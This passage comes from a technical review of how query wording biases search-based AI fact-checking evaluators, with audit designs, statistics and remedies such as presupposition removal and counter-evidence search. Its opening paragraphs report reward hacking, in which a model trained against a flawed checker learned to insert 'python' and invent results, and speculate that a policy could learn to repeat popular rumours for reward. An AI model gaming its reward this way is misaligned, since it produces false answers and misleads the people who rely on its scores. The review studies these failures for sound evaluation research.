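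However, the errors from loaded queries are unlikely to be random, because they depend on what the claim says and which pages repeat it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors in the checker by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors delayed learning but did little harm to the final result. When the checker wrongly accepted any answer close to the right one, the models learned to get close and stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write code-like text with made-up results. According to Gupta and Joshi, that model solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker.

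Something similar could happen in fact-checking. An evaluator that copies claims into its queries will tend to accept false claims that many websites repeat in the same words. A model in training could then learn to state popular rumours in their usual phrasing, because the evaluator would reward them and might not reward corrections. None of these studies tests this, and the effect may well be weaker than in the arithmetic experiment, because a model can add the word "python" to any answer but can't find a popular rumour to fit every question. Egashira and colleagues also found that an error the model could hardly exploit only delayed training. In a study of faulty software tests included in Gupta and Joshi's survey, false acceptances inflated the training reward by about 8 points but did not affect accuracy on new problems.

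Errors can build up in FACTALIGN because training is repeated. Huang and Chen ran three rounds, and in each one the evaluator labelled fresh answers from the previous round's model. Gemma-2B, a small model, went from 67 factual claims per answer to 135, while the share that the evaluator marked as supported rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Most of the improvement in its F1 score therefore came from making more claims. The number marked as unsupported also rose, from about 15 per answer to about 28.

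Huang and Chen tested the trained models mainly with an evaluator much like the one that had supplied the training labels, using the same language model and the same search over Wikipedia. If that evaluator wrongly accepts certain claims, training will encourage the models to make them and the test will count them as correct. Huang and Chen acknowledge that automatic evaluators make mistakes, and they also scored the models with FActScore, which doesn't depend on a model's choice of query. Gemma-2B's FActScore rose from 57.0% to 59.8%, so errors caused by query wording probably don't explain the whole improvement.

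## Testing an evaluator for sensitivity to query wording

An auditor can measure how much query wording affects an evaluator by giving it the same claims several times and changing only the query. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024), a survey, recommends something similar for prompts, which is that benchmarks report how much performance varies with wording instead of giving results for one fixed prompt. Several of the studies discussed here run parts of the test described below, but none runs all of it.

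### Choosing the claims

The test needs equal numbers of true and false claims, say 100 of each. If every claim were false, an evaluator that refuted everything would get a perfect score, and any query that made it refute more claims would look like an improvement. AVERITEC is skewed in this direction, though less severely, because journalists mostly check doubtful claims. In its test set, 62% of claims are refuted and only 25.5% supported. Its development set of 500 claims has about 122 supported and 305 refuted, which is enough for a balanced sample.

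Testing only true claims would be just as misleading. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions*, Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi (2023) built the five-level scale of health questions described earlier and applied it to 1,945 claims. When the question changed from neutral to expressing a tentative belief, the early OpenAI model InstructGPT's agreement with true claims rose from 66% to 82%, but its agreement with false claims also rose, from 32% to 53%. The results for true claims alone would have wrongly suggested that the model had improved.

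Some of the false claims should rest on a false assumption. "The council stopped buying faulty steel after the Harlow Bridge closed" is an example if the council never bought any. Both *refuted* and *not enough evidence* are defensible verdicts on such a claim, so the auditor should decide which to accept before the test and report the results for these claims separately.

### Writing the queries and fixing the rest

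Each claim needs a copied, a presupposing, a neutral and an opposing query. All four should contain the names and dates that identify the subject, or the neutral query may do badly just because it is vague. A second person who doesn't know the intended type of each query can classify them with the earlier checklist. Varying the phrasing within each type also helps. Kaur and colleagues wrote five templates for each level of their scale and picked one at random for each claim, so their results don't depend on a single phrase.

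The auditor then sends these queries to the search engine in place of the evaluator's own. This measures how the evaluator handles loaded queries. Measuring how often it writes them requires classifying the queries in its ordinary logs. An evaluator that searches repeatedly is worth testing twice, once with a single search and once with only the first query replaced and later searches left unchanged. Comparing the results shows whether the later searches offset the effect of a loaded first query.

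Everything except the query's wording must stay the same: the claim, the verifier and its instructions, the search index and the number of results. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of models that check citations, changing only the instructions cut GPT-5.1's false alarm rate from 58.0% to 21.2%. An auditor who changed both the instructions and the query could easily attribute an effect of that size to the search.

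### Measures for each stage

For n claims and k results per query, the main measures are:

- Word overlap with the claim: |Q ∩ C| / |Q ∪ C|, where Q and C are the sets of content words in the query and the claim.
- Overlap of result sets: |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the sets of documents that two queries return.
- Supporting and opposing shares: S / k and O / k, where S results support the claim and O results oppose it.
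- Counter-evidence surfaced: the number of claims with at least one opposing document in the results, divided by n.
- Counter-evidence opened: the number of claims for which the model opens at least one opposing document, divided by n.
- Verdicts changed: the number of claims whose verdict differs between two queries, divided by n.
- Net shift towards *supported*: (b − c) / n, where b claims move to *supported* and c claims move away from it.

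The first measure checks that the queries differ as intended. For the Harlow Bridge claim, matching words as before gives 1.00 for the copied query, 0.83 for the presupposing query and 0.57 for the neutral query. Counting the disputed words separately shows the difference between the copied and neutral queries more clearly.

Two queries can return the same documents in a different order, which matters if the model reads only the first few. Bakke and Heggelund measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put their shared documents in the same order and −1 if they reverse it. The correlation was 0.48 between the results for the supporting and refuting versions of their queries, which means that about 74% of pairs of shared documents were in the same order in both lists, if there were no ties.

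A page's stance depends on the whole claim. A page that confirms the bridge closed in 2024 but gives no cause doesn't support the claim about faulty steel, and counting it as support would make every query look loaded. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives its judge a separate label, *partial*, for passages like this. It also instructs the judge that a measurement for another year does not by itself refute a claim about this year.

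The rates at which counter-evidence is surfaced and opened, each computed over all n claims, are safer for comparing queries than the opened rate divided by the surfaced rate. That ratio shows how often the model reads the counter-evidence it finds, but counter-evidence may surface for different claims under different queries, so the ratios for two queries may describe different sets of claims.

### A worked example

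Suppose an auditor tests 200 claims, 100 true and 100 false, and the evaluator labels each one *supported* or *refuted*. These invented figures compare the neutral and copied queries:

| | Copied query: supported | Copied query: refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral query: supported | 94 | 6 |
| Neutral query: refuted | 18 | 82 |

The copied query changes 24 verdicts (12%), moving 18 claims from *refuted* to *supported* and 6 the other way. The label totals show only the net shift of 12 claims, or 6 percentage points, as *supported* rises from 100 to 112.

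An exact McNemar test, which Xiao and Yu also use, shows whether the shift could easily be due to chance. It ignores the 176 claims whose verdict stayed the same. If the wording made no difference, each of the other 24 would be as likely to move one way as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is twice the probability of getting 6 or fewer heads in 24 tosses:

p = 2 × [C(24, 0) + C(24, 1) + … + C(24, 6)] / 2²⁴ = 2 × 190,051 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.023

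Here C(24, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 24 claims. A p-value of 0.023 is fairly good evidence of a shift, but the shift could be trivial or serious, since an approximate 95% confidence interval for its size runs from 1 to 11 points. A smaller test might have missed it. If 6 claims had moved one way and 2 the other, the same three-to-one ratio, p would have been 0.29.

The result is also weaker if the auditor compared all three loaded queries with the neutral one and reported the comparison with the smallest p-value. Xiao and Yu adjust for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by 3. That would raise the value to 0.068, above the usual threshold of 0.05. An auditor who cares most about copied queries should therefore name that comparison as the main one before running the test.

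Finding no significant shift does not show that the evaluator is robust. Xiao and Yu call two conditions equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within 5 points of zero. Sonnet 5 showed no detectable loss, but its interval ran from −5.05 to +1.00, so it narrowly failed the equivalence test.

Overall accuracy may not reveal the shift. Suppose half of the claims moving in each direction are true. The copied query then corrects 12 verdicts and makes 12 others wrong, so overall accuracy stays the same. But the evaluator now gets 6 more true claims right and 6 more false claims wrong. The auditor should therefore report accuracy on true and false claims separately.

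### Running the same query twice

A language model can give different verdicts on the same claim and evidence, so some of the 24 changes might have happened even if the wording had stayed the same. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, show how large this variation can be. They gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in a positive or a negative way, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?". The two answers agreed on what the same evidence showed only 72.0% of the time.

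The positive and negative questions led to different conclusions 28% of the time, but the framing added only about 4 points of that disagreement. When Yun and colleagues asked the positive question twice, the answers disagreed about 24% of the time (they agreed 76.2% of the time). The 4-point estimate is slightly uncertain because the researchers didn't repeat the negative question, and answers to it might vary more from run to run.

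An auditor should therefore run both the neutral and the copied query twice. If D is the share of verdicts that differ between two runs, then:

excess change = D(neutral, copied) − ½ × [D(neutral, neutral again) + D(copied, copied again)]

Suppose that 12% of verdicts change when the auditor switches from the neutral query to the copied one, while 7% change when the auditor repeats the neutral query and 9% when the auditor repeats the copied one. The two repeat rates average 8%, so the excess is 4 percentage points. If the wording doesn't alter any claim's chance of getting each verdict, the excess will be zero on average. The excess understates the share of claims that the wording affects, because a claim whose chance of being *supported* rises from 50% to 70% counts as only 0.04 of a claim.

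The McNemar test doesn't need this correction, because ordinary variation should move about as many claims one way as the other. The repeated runs check that assumption. If the second neutral run also shows a net shift towards *supported*, something other than the wording has changed.

More runs give a steadier estimate. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) runs each input three times and reports the share of claims that get the same verdict every time. That share measures consistency, not quality, because an evaluator that accepts every claim would score 100%.

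### Checking a claim and its negation

A claim and its negation can't both be true, so an evaluator that checks them separately and supports both must be wrong at least once. The measure is:

double support = number of pairs with both verdicts *supported* / number of pairs

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, look for cases where a model affirms both a claim and its negation. In one of their examples, cited in *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), the largest Llama 2 model answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. The model contradicted itself without a search, so support for both a claim and its negation does not by itself indicate a loaded query.

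A neutral query lets the auditor separate the effect of query wording from errors in the verdict step. "Harlow Bridge closure 2024 cause" suits both the claim and its negation, so with a saved set of results the verifier gets the same evidence both times. If it supports both statements, the error is in the verdict step. The auditor can then repeat the test with queries copied from each statement. If the verifier now supports both statements more often, beyond ordinary variation, the change in queries caused the increase.

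This second part works less well with keyword search, which doesn't treat "not" as negation, so the queries copied from a claim and its negation may return almost the same pages. A rival claim works better because the query copied from it contains different disputed words. For example, "Corroded cables were the sole cause of the Harlow Bridge's closure" and "Faulty steel was the sole cause of the Harlow Bridge's closure" can't both be true. They could both be false, however, so only supporting both counts as an error.

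Writing the negation also takes care. "The Harlow Bridge was closed in 2024 because of steel that was not faulty" contains a "not" but is still false. In *FactKG* (2023), a collection of claims for testing fact-checkers, negating a supported claim makes it *refuted*, but negating a refuted claim makes it *supported* only if the negation falls on the part that was wrong. Putting "It is not the case that" in front of the whole claim is clumsy but avoids the mistake.

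An auditor who has a model write the negations should check them by hand. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) requires the negation to apply to the whole statement. Human reviewers and a language model agreed that 185 of 240 items met this standard and 18 did not, and they disagreed about the other 37.

Claims with a false assumption need separate treatment here too. If the council never bought faulty steel, then "the council stopped buying faulty steel" and "the council did not stop buying faulty steel" are both misleading. An evaluator may therefore be right to refute both, but supporting both is still an error.

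### Swapping the evidence

When a copied query changes the verdict, the search may have returned worse evidence, or the verifier may have read the same evidence differently because the query was in front of it. To tell these apart, the auditor saves the evidence from each query and gives it to the verdict step together with the other query. Continuing the invented example, the table shows how many of the 200 claims the evaluator supports:

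| Query shown to the verdict step | Evidence from the neutral query | Evidence from the copied query |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 100 | 110 |
| Copied | 102 | 112 |

Changing the evidence adds 10 *supported* verdicts whichever query the verifier sees, while changing the query it sees adds only 2. Most of the problem is therefore in retrieval, and a better query should help. If the figures had been 100 and 102 in the first row and 110 and 112 in the second, the problem would have been in how the verifier reads the evidence, and it would be better for the auditor to hide the query from the verdict step.

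Published studies cover parts of this table. Yun and colleagues changed the question but kept the evidence fixed, so their 4-point difference reflects only an effect on reading. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* also varies the documents, which brings it closer to the full table, but its phrasings express the user's view and are not search queries. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tests verifiers on fixed evidence, which is the right setting for comparing how well they read.

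Many evaluators give the verdict step only the claim and the evidence. The two rows would then be identical apart from ordinary variation, but a retrieval problem and a reading problem could still occur together. A person can then read the evidence behind the 18 claims that moved to *supported*. If the pages favour a false claim, the search is at fault. If they include a sound refutation, such as the fact-check about the Harlow Bridge, the verifier misread the evidence.

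The auditor should keep the order and length of the documents the same when swapping them, since both can affect the verdict. If the evaluator chooses which pages to open, the auditor should also swap the lists of results and let the evaluator choose from them. Giving it the full text of every page would hide a failure to open the right one.

### Ways the test can mislead

Live search results change, so if the auditor runs all the neutral queries on Monday and all the copied ones on Friday, a fact-check published on Wednesday could look like an effect of wording. Using saved results prevents this. If that isn't possible, the auditor should run each claim's queries close together and in random order. Schlichtkrull and colleagues saved their annotators' evidence pages to the Internet Archive, which also lets others repeat the work after a page disappears.

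Existing fact-checks can reveal the answer to an evaluator. Schlichtkrull and colleagues let their annotators search only for pages published before each claim, but Google sometimes gets publication dates wrong, and another organisation may have checked the claim already. They estimate that about 6% of the answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites. If the index includes such pages, every query may find the refutation, making the evaluator look robust. Removing them can also distort the results, because copied queries are good at finding fact-checks and may look worse without them than they would in everyday use. An auditor can report the results both with and without these pages.

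A model may also have learned the answer during training. To check for this, the auditor can ask for a verdict without any evidence, as Bakke and Heggelund did, and then look separately at the claims that the model gets wrong or can't judge. The auditor can also use invented claims. With neutral questions, the four systems that Kaur and colleagues tested agreed with 23 to 32% of existing false claims but 49 to 55% of invented ones. Memory probably explains part of that gap, although invented health claims also lack published refutations.

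*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) instead edits documents to contradict what a model would expect, but does not check that models held those expectations, so the run without evidence is still necessary. Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds avoid this problem, but their very short documents are much easier to read than real web pages.

Refusals and empty answers can distort the comparison if one query produces more of them. Fable 5 gave no usable answer in 63 of 200 trials when the user made no suggestion, and in 31 of 200 when the user suggested a wrong answer. Only 117 of the 200 pairs had usable answers in both conditions. Depending on what the missing answers would have been, the effect of the wrong suggestion on accuracy could have been anywhere from a 17-point drop to a 30-point rise. An auditor should count refusals as a separate outcome and calculate this range, because dropping the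 incomplete pairs would hide the uncertainty.

The stance labels are another weak point, because they usually come from a language model as well. Kaur and colleagues compared labels from several such models with human labels on 463 pairs of claims and responses. The best model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.90. But they used only pairs on which all the annotators agreed, which were presumably easier, and the model did worse on responses that partly supported and partly refuted a claim.

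Labelling errors that are equally common for every query mostly make the differences between queries look smaller. Errors that are more common for one type of query are a bigger problem because they can create a difference that isn't real. For example, a page that quotes a false claim to refute it is easy to mislabel as support, and queries that copy the claim's wording may return more such pages than neutral queries do. A person should therefore label a sample of the pages returned by each type of query, without knowing which query returned each page.

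Even a good labeller can misgrade an answer when given only part of the text. Xiao and Yu found that their system had graded some answers from only the first 2,000 characters. When they regraded the 342 affected records using the full text, 35 grades changed.

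## Rewriting questions so that they assume less

If an audit shows that presupposing queries change an evaluator's verdicts, one remedy is to identify the assumptions and check them first. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, illustrate this with the claim "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928". A model that splits the claim into questions may ask "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?", which assumes that there was an Oscar that year and that a Bollywood film won it. In their method, a model rewrites this as three questions:

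- Was there an Oscar in 1928?
- If there was, did any Bollywood film win it?
- If so, which one?

The first Oscars were awarded in 1929, so the answer to the first question is "no" and the other two don't arise.

Asking whether a Bollywood film won would not have assumed that one did, but the examples in Roy Dipta and Ferraro's splitting prompt encourage "which" and "when" questions. In one, a claim that a parkway opened in 2001 becomes "When was the parkway opened?" Omitting the disputed year is useful, but the question assumes that the parkway opened. "Which" questions likewise omit the claim's answer but assume that there is one. A yes/no question usually assumes less but repeats the claim's answer.

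### Applying the method to the Harlow Bridge

1. Turn the claim into questions. A model might write "When did the Harlow Bridge close?" and "Which steel defect closed it?"
2. List what each question takes for granted. Both assume that the bridge exists and closed, and the second also assumes that a steel defect was the cause.
3. Turn each assumption that the verdict depends on into a question of its own, starting with the most basic.
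4. Make each later question conditional on the earlier answers.

The result might look like this:

| Question | When to ask it | Search query |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a Harlow Bridge? | Always | Harlow Bridge |
| Did it close in 2024? | If the bridge exists | Harlow Bridge 2024 |
| What caused the closure? | If it closed in 2024 | Harlow Bridge closure 2024 cause |
| Did the condition of the steel contribute? | If the pages disagree about the cause | Harlow Bridge steel inspection |

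The third column is necessary because a question without presuppositions can still make a loaded query. In the earlier three-page BM25 example, each page gets the same score for "did the Harlow Bridge contain faulty steel" as for "why did faulty steel close the Harlow Bridge", and the rumour still ranks first, because none of the pages contains the words that differ between the two queries. Removing the presupposition therefore doesn't improve this ranking unless the words "faulty steel" are removed too.

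Michael Caulfield gives students similar advice in *Web Literacy for Student Fact-Checkers*, which Lumen Learning reproduces. He warns that even "Did the Holocaust happen?" implies doubt, and suggests starting with the noun alone. For a claim about women's pay, he recommends searching for "wage gap" instead of a specific number of cents on the dollar. This is practical advice rather than an experimental result, but it fits what the BM25 formula predicts.

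### Where the method comes from

Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, developed a method for questions that have no good answer. In January 2021, Google answered their title question with "Thomas Edison", who was not a linguist. They also examined 100 unanswerable questions from a collection of real Google searches, and two annotators agreed that 30 contained an assumption the linked Wikipedia page didn't support.

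Their system lists a question's presuppositions, checks each one and explains any that fail. The first step uses fixed rules for trigger words, and 134 of the 162 presuppositions it produced were valid. One of the invalid ones was that a bachelor has a degree, which a rule inferred from "Bachelor's degree". Checking the presuppositions was harder. The best checker judged whether a Wikipedia page supported a presupposition with 79% accuracy, while always choosing the more common label would have scored 78%. Its lead was larger on a measure that gives both labels equal weight, where it scored 0.60 against 0.44.

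For the third step, Kim and colleagues used the wording "we could not verify that…" instead of calling the assumption false. Their checker read only one page, and another page might have confirmed the assumption. Similarly, a page showing that the bridge stayed open throughout 2024 refutes the claim, but a search that finds nothing about a closure justifies only a verdict of *not enough evidence*.

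The practice of splitting a claim into questions has a separate origin. In *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) had annotators read professional fact-checks of 1,200 political claims and write the yes/no questions that each fact-check answered, about 2.7 per claim. Some questions were *literal*, following from the claim's words, and others were *implied*. For a claim that Nancy Pelosi bought Tesla stock the day before an order on electric vehicles, an implied question was whether the purchase was improper insider trading.

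Implied questions were much harder to generate. A trained T5 model given only the claim and its context produced 74% of the literal questions but 18% of the implied ones. Adding the fact-checkers' explanation raised these figures to 95% and 50%. T5 is weak by current standards, but the improvement suggests that an evaluator should read about the subject before it finalizes its questions. Rewriting can remove an assumption from a question, but it can't supply an important question that the model didn't generate.

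### Measuring the two steps separately

Roy Dipta and Ferraro tested splitting and presupposition removal on BioNLI, which contains 5,073 biomedical claims, and WiCE, which contains 358 claims from Wikipedia. They mainly used QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model, and also tested OpenAI's o4-mini on WiCE and a balanced sample of 300 BioNLI claims. Each model judged claims in three ways: directly, with a list of questions produced by splitting the claim, and with a version of that list that a model had rewritten to remove presuppositions.

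They repeated this with three prompts. They wrote two, SG1 and SG2, and adapted the third from *MiniCheck* (2024), a study of checking claims against documents. SG1 and SG2 contain nearly the same instructions in a different order. The table gives QwQ-32B's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported claims and on refuted ones.

| Dataset and prompt | Direct | After splitting | After removing assumptions |
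|---|---|---|---|
| BioNLI, SG1 | 72.3 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| BioNLI, SG2 | 73.7 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| BioNLI, MiniCheck | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| WiCE, SG1 | 73.4 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| WiCE, SG2 | 76.4 | 79.3 | 79.0 |
| WiCE, MiniCheck | 80.7 | 81.7 | 82.3 |

Removing presuppositions lowered accuracy in two of the six rows, although Roy Dipta and Ferraro write that it improves performance in every setting. Averaged over the six, splitting added 2.7 points and removing presuppositions added nothing.

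With o4-mini, the second step, removing assumptions, looks better on biomedical claims. It added between 1.3 and 3.5 points on the 300 BioNLI claims, depending on the prompt, but the average gain of 2.6 points is only about eight claims. On WiCE, the change ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 0.7. Roy Dipta and Ferraro suggest that stronger models make better use of the rewritten questions, which is plausible but needs a larger test.

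They also present the method as making accuracy depend less on the prompt. On BioNLI, the full method shrank the gap between QwQ-32B's best and worst prompts from 5.2 points to 1.8, but splitting alone shrank it to 1.5. On WiCE, splitting alone cut the gap from 7.3 points to 3.5, and removing assumptions then widened it to 5.8. Switching from SG1 to the MiniCheck prompt, without any questions, would have helped more than either step on WiCE and almost as much as both steps together on BioNLI.

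The questions also changed which errors the model made. With SG1 on BioNLI, it correctly rejected 51% of false claims when judging directly, 65% after splitting and 68% after removing assumptions. Its accuracy on true claims fell from 94% to 88% and then 87%. This trade-off suits an evaluator that accepts too many claims, but it would make an overly strict one worse.

This experiment doesn't test search, because the models received the evidence in advance. They also received all the questions at once, so a "no" to one question couldn't end the check. Roy Dipta and Ferraro did not check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions, and the two worked examples in their paper suggest that many were not. In both examples, the rewritten list still contains every original question. In one, the question of where a genetic mutation is expressed, "if such a mutation exists",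 comes before the question of whether a mutation causes the condition. The comparison is therefore closer to a test of adding questions than of removing assumptions, and a version that removed the assumptions more thoroughly might do better or worse.

### The cost of more questions

In the two worked examples, rewriting increased the number of questions from 3 to 12 and from 5 to 20. The list of 20 includes "Does DM exist?", where DM is the disease in the claim. The model overlooked some of these questions and wrongly rejected a true claim.

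Because a model rewrites each question separately, a claim with five questions takes seven model calls: one to split the claim, five to rewrite the questions and one to reach a verdict. In a search-based evaluator, the searches would cost more. If each question got the five searches that SAFE runs per fact by default, 20 questions would need 100 searches.

Each extra question is also a chance to make a mistake. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a common rule for combining answers: the claim is *refuted* if any part is refuted, *not enough evidence* if no part is refuted but at least one is uncertain, and *supported* only if every part is supported. Suppose that a checker accepts each true part 95% of the time and that its errors are independent. It will accept a true claim with three parts 86% of the time, but one with 20 parts only 36%.

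CREDENCE also explains why splitting can be worth this risk. When a model judges a three-part claim without splitting it, strong evidence for two parts can hide evidence that contradicts the third. (CREDENCE's description of its experiment also mentions a majority vote, which would bring the problem back because two true parts could outvote a false one.) Similarly, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* reports that the model repeatedly made the mistake of accepting a complex claim on partial evidence because it had not split the claim.

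The errors don't come mainly from badly written parts, at least in one system. *VetScore* (2026), an evaluator for answers to veterinary questions, had problems in 11 of 120 splits that its developers checked by hand. Correcting them changed the average score by only 0.006 across the whole sample. What the parts are about, and whether there is evidence for each, seems to matter more:

- **Evidence for each part.** In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised the F1 score by about 0.06 on a dataset where each part had its own matching evidence. Reusing the evidence for the whole claim made almost no difference there, and on another dataset, splitting without matching evidence lowered the score by 0.07.
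- **Side issues.** *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims made verdicts worse, mainly because some questions drew the model's reasoning away from the facts in dispute.
- **Claims of different complexity.** *QuanTemp* (2024) found a large overall benefit from splitting numerical claims, but gives examples of wrong verdicts from splitting too finely and from not splitting enough. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise warns that a fixed way of splitting may not suit claims that contain different amounts of information.

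*MiniCheck* found no consistent gain from splitting claims into two to four facts, and splitting multiplied the computation by the same factor. It recommended against splitting claims until doing so clearly improved accuracy.

### Training a model to ask useful questions

*DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) compared eight existing splitting methods with a plain prompt, all using the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The plain prompt averaged 83.7% balanced accuracy across nine datasets, while the splitting methods scored between 75.2% and 81.9%. The same model reached 86.3% after being trained to ask better questions. Without training, splitting scored highest only with larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so its value probably depends on how well the model can use the questions.

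The most relevant part of the training is a reward for questions that affect the verdict. A judge model tries to reach the verdict from all the answers, and then again with one answer left out:

| Verdict with the answer | Verdict without it | Score for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1 (necessary) |
| Right | Right | +½ (redundant) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 (neutral) |
| Wrong | Right | −1 (harmful) |

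The reward for the whole list is the lowest score among its questions, so several good questions can't offset a harmful one. Roy Dipta and colleagues first asked the judge to rate each question's relevance, but it gave nearly every question about 0.9, even those only loosely related to the claim. Removing the leave-one-out reward lowered performance by 4.8 points on two datasets not used in training, but by only 0.1 points on the other nine.

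This test measures whether a question is useful, not whether it is free of presuppositions. The model also received its evidence in advance, so it is unclear whether the trained questions would make good search queries.

### Checkers that reject true assumptions

A model that checks a question's assumptions first can end the fact-check too early if it rejects a true one. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, published in August 2026, found that methods better at catching false assumptions in users' questions tend to do worse on ordinary questions. To find out why, the researchers gave models the assumptions on their own and asked whether each was true or false. The assumptions came from questions about cancer and from synthetic questions such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?"

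| Model and evidence | Cancer: false ones rejected | Cancer: true ones accepted | Synthetic: false ones rejected | Synthetic: true ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no documents | 93% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96% | 31% | 94% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 94% | 42% | 95% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, four passages | 97% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The high figures for false presuppositions mean little alone, as with a test made up only of false claims. The researchers conclude that the models reject assumptions they can't prove. This contrasts with the earlier finding that models often leave false assumptions unchallenged when answering questions. Asking a model to look for false assumptions seems to make it more likely to reject true ones too.

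How much this matters depends on how common false assumptions are. The researchers judged that about 13 of 100 questions from real chatbot conversations contained one. They scored answers from 1 to 5, and their published results give these averages for Gemini 3 Flash on cancer questions without documents:

| Method | Questions with a false assumption | Ordinary questions | Average if 13% have a false assumption |
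|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Look for false assumptions first | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |

On these figures, looking for false assumptions first would give a better average only if more than about 60% of questions contained one. This is an extreme case. With web search, the same method answered 99% of ordinary questions normally, but it fully corrected only 28% of the false assumptions, about the same as answering directly. Search made the model more likely to accept assumptions, but no better at telling true ones from false ones.

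The problem could be worse in a chain of conditional questions. If a checker accepts 76% of true assumptions and its errors are independent, it will accept both of two true assumptions only 58% of the time. It might wrongly reject the assumption that the Harlow Bridge closed in 2024 and mark the claim *refuted* without reaching the question about the cause of the closure. That verdict would be right for the wrong reason, but the same error would also lead the checker to mark a true claim about corroded cables *refuted*.

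Some of the over-rejection may come from the prompt, which allowed only "true" or "false". A model that finds no evidence either way has to guess, and may default to rejecting the assumption. Kim and colleagues' "could not verify" would give it a third option. Unless a page contradicts the assumption, an evaluator could also go on to the next neutral question, since a page about the cause of the closure may also confirm that the bridge closed. The study did not test whether this would make models reject fewer true assumptions.

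### When to stop splitting

No study discussed here tests a complete stopping rule for a search-based evaluator. The leave-one-out test and the evidence on the costs of splitting suggest the following one:

1. Give an assumption its own question only if the verdict would change were it false.
2. Skip the question if a reliable page has already answered it.
3. Keep two parts together if a search is unlikely to find separate evidence for each.
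4. Stop when the evidence settles the verdict, or when no likely answer to a remaining question would change it.

When shortening a list of questions, an evaluator should remove one at a time and repeat the test after each removal. If two questions cover the same point, each can look redundant because the other is there, but removing both would leave that point unchecked.

For the Harlow Bridge, the evaluator can start with "Harlow Bridge closure 2024 cause". If this returns the inspection report, one page confirms that the bridge exists, that it closed in 2024 and that corroded cables were the cause. The report also says that the girders were sound, so the evaluator doesn't need to ask a separate question about the steel. If the search finds no sign of a closure, the evaluator should ask whether the bridge closed at all.

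## Searching for evidence against the claim

Rewriting a query removes loaded words, but those words sometimes lead to the right page, partly because fact-checks repeat the claims they refute. The other remedy is to use two queries, one in the claim's own words and one for evidence against the claim.

### A prompt that calls the claim outrageous

The AVERITEC baseline, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues published in 2023, already did something like this. It first searches Google with the claim's verbs, nouns and adjectives and keeps the pages from the first 30 results. BLOOM, a language model with 7 billion parameters, then writes questions about the claim, which the baseline also sends to Google. The prompt for BLOOM begins with ten examples taken from the most similar claims in the training data. It then presents the new claim in the same form as the examples, starting with the word "Outrageously",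 naming the speaker, stating the claim and ending with "Criticism includes questions like:".

Schlichtkrull and colleagues write that the hostile tone was "crucial for finding additional useful search results" beyond those returned by searching for the claim itself. They don't publish a comparison with a neutral prompt, so this is an observation from development, not a measured effect. In their hand check, described earlier, they found useful evidence for 9 of 20 claims, but they pooled the results for the claim with those for the generated questions, so we can't tell how much the questions or their tone helped.

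The examples in the prompt are also much milder than its opening. Schlichtkrull and colleagues print five examples, which contain seven questions. Four turn the claim, or part of it, into a yes/no question, such as whether Bill Gates is quoted as telling people to be nice to nerds. Two are neutral questions about the price of petrol in Nigeria and in Saudi Arabia, used to check a claim that compares them. The last is about how large the Republicans' Senate majority was when a bill became law, which presupposes that they had a majority and that the bill became law. None of the seven is an opposing query, so a hostile prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will search for evidence against the claim.

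Variety may explain some of the benefit. BLOOM did better at this step than Vicuna, a newer and larger model. Schlichtkrull and colleagues attribute this mainly to the wider range of topics in BLOOM's questions, which led to more varied pages. A prompt that asked for several neutral questions on different aspects of the claim might have worked just as well.

### Telling a model to look for counter-evidence

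Xiao and Yu tested two instructions in their fictional worlds, where a user's wrong guess had lowered the accuracy of six models. They left the guess in place and added one sentence to the model's standing instructions. In one version, they told the model to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. In the other, they told it to "open and read at least one source supporting each candidate answer you have seen".

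The table gives the change in percentage points compared with the same wrong guess and no added instruction. "Surfaced" and "opened" refer to counter-evidence.

| Model | Search against: surfaced | Search against: opened | Search against: accuracy | Read both: surfaced | Read both: opened | Read both: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +35.0 | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.5 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
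| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
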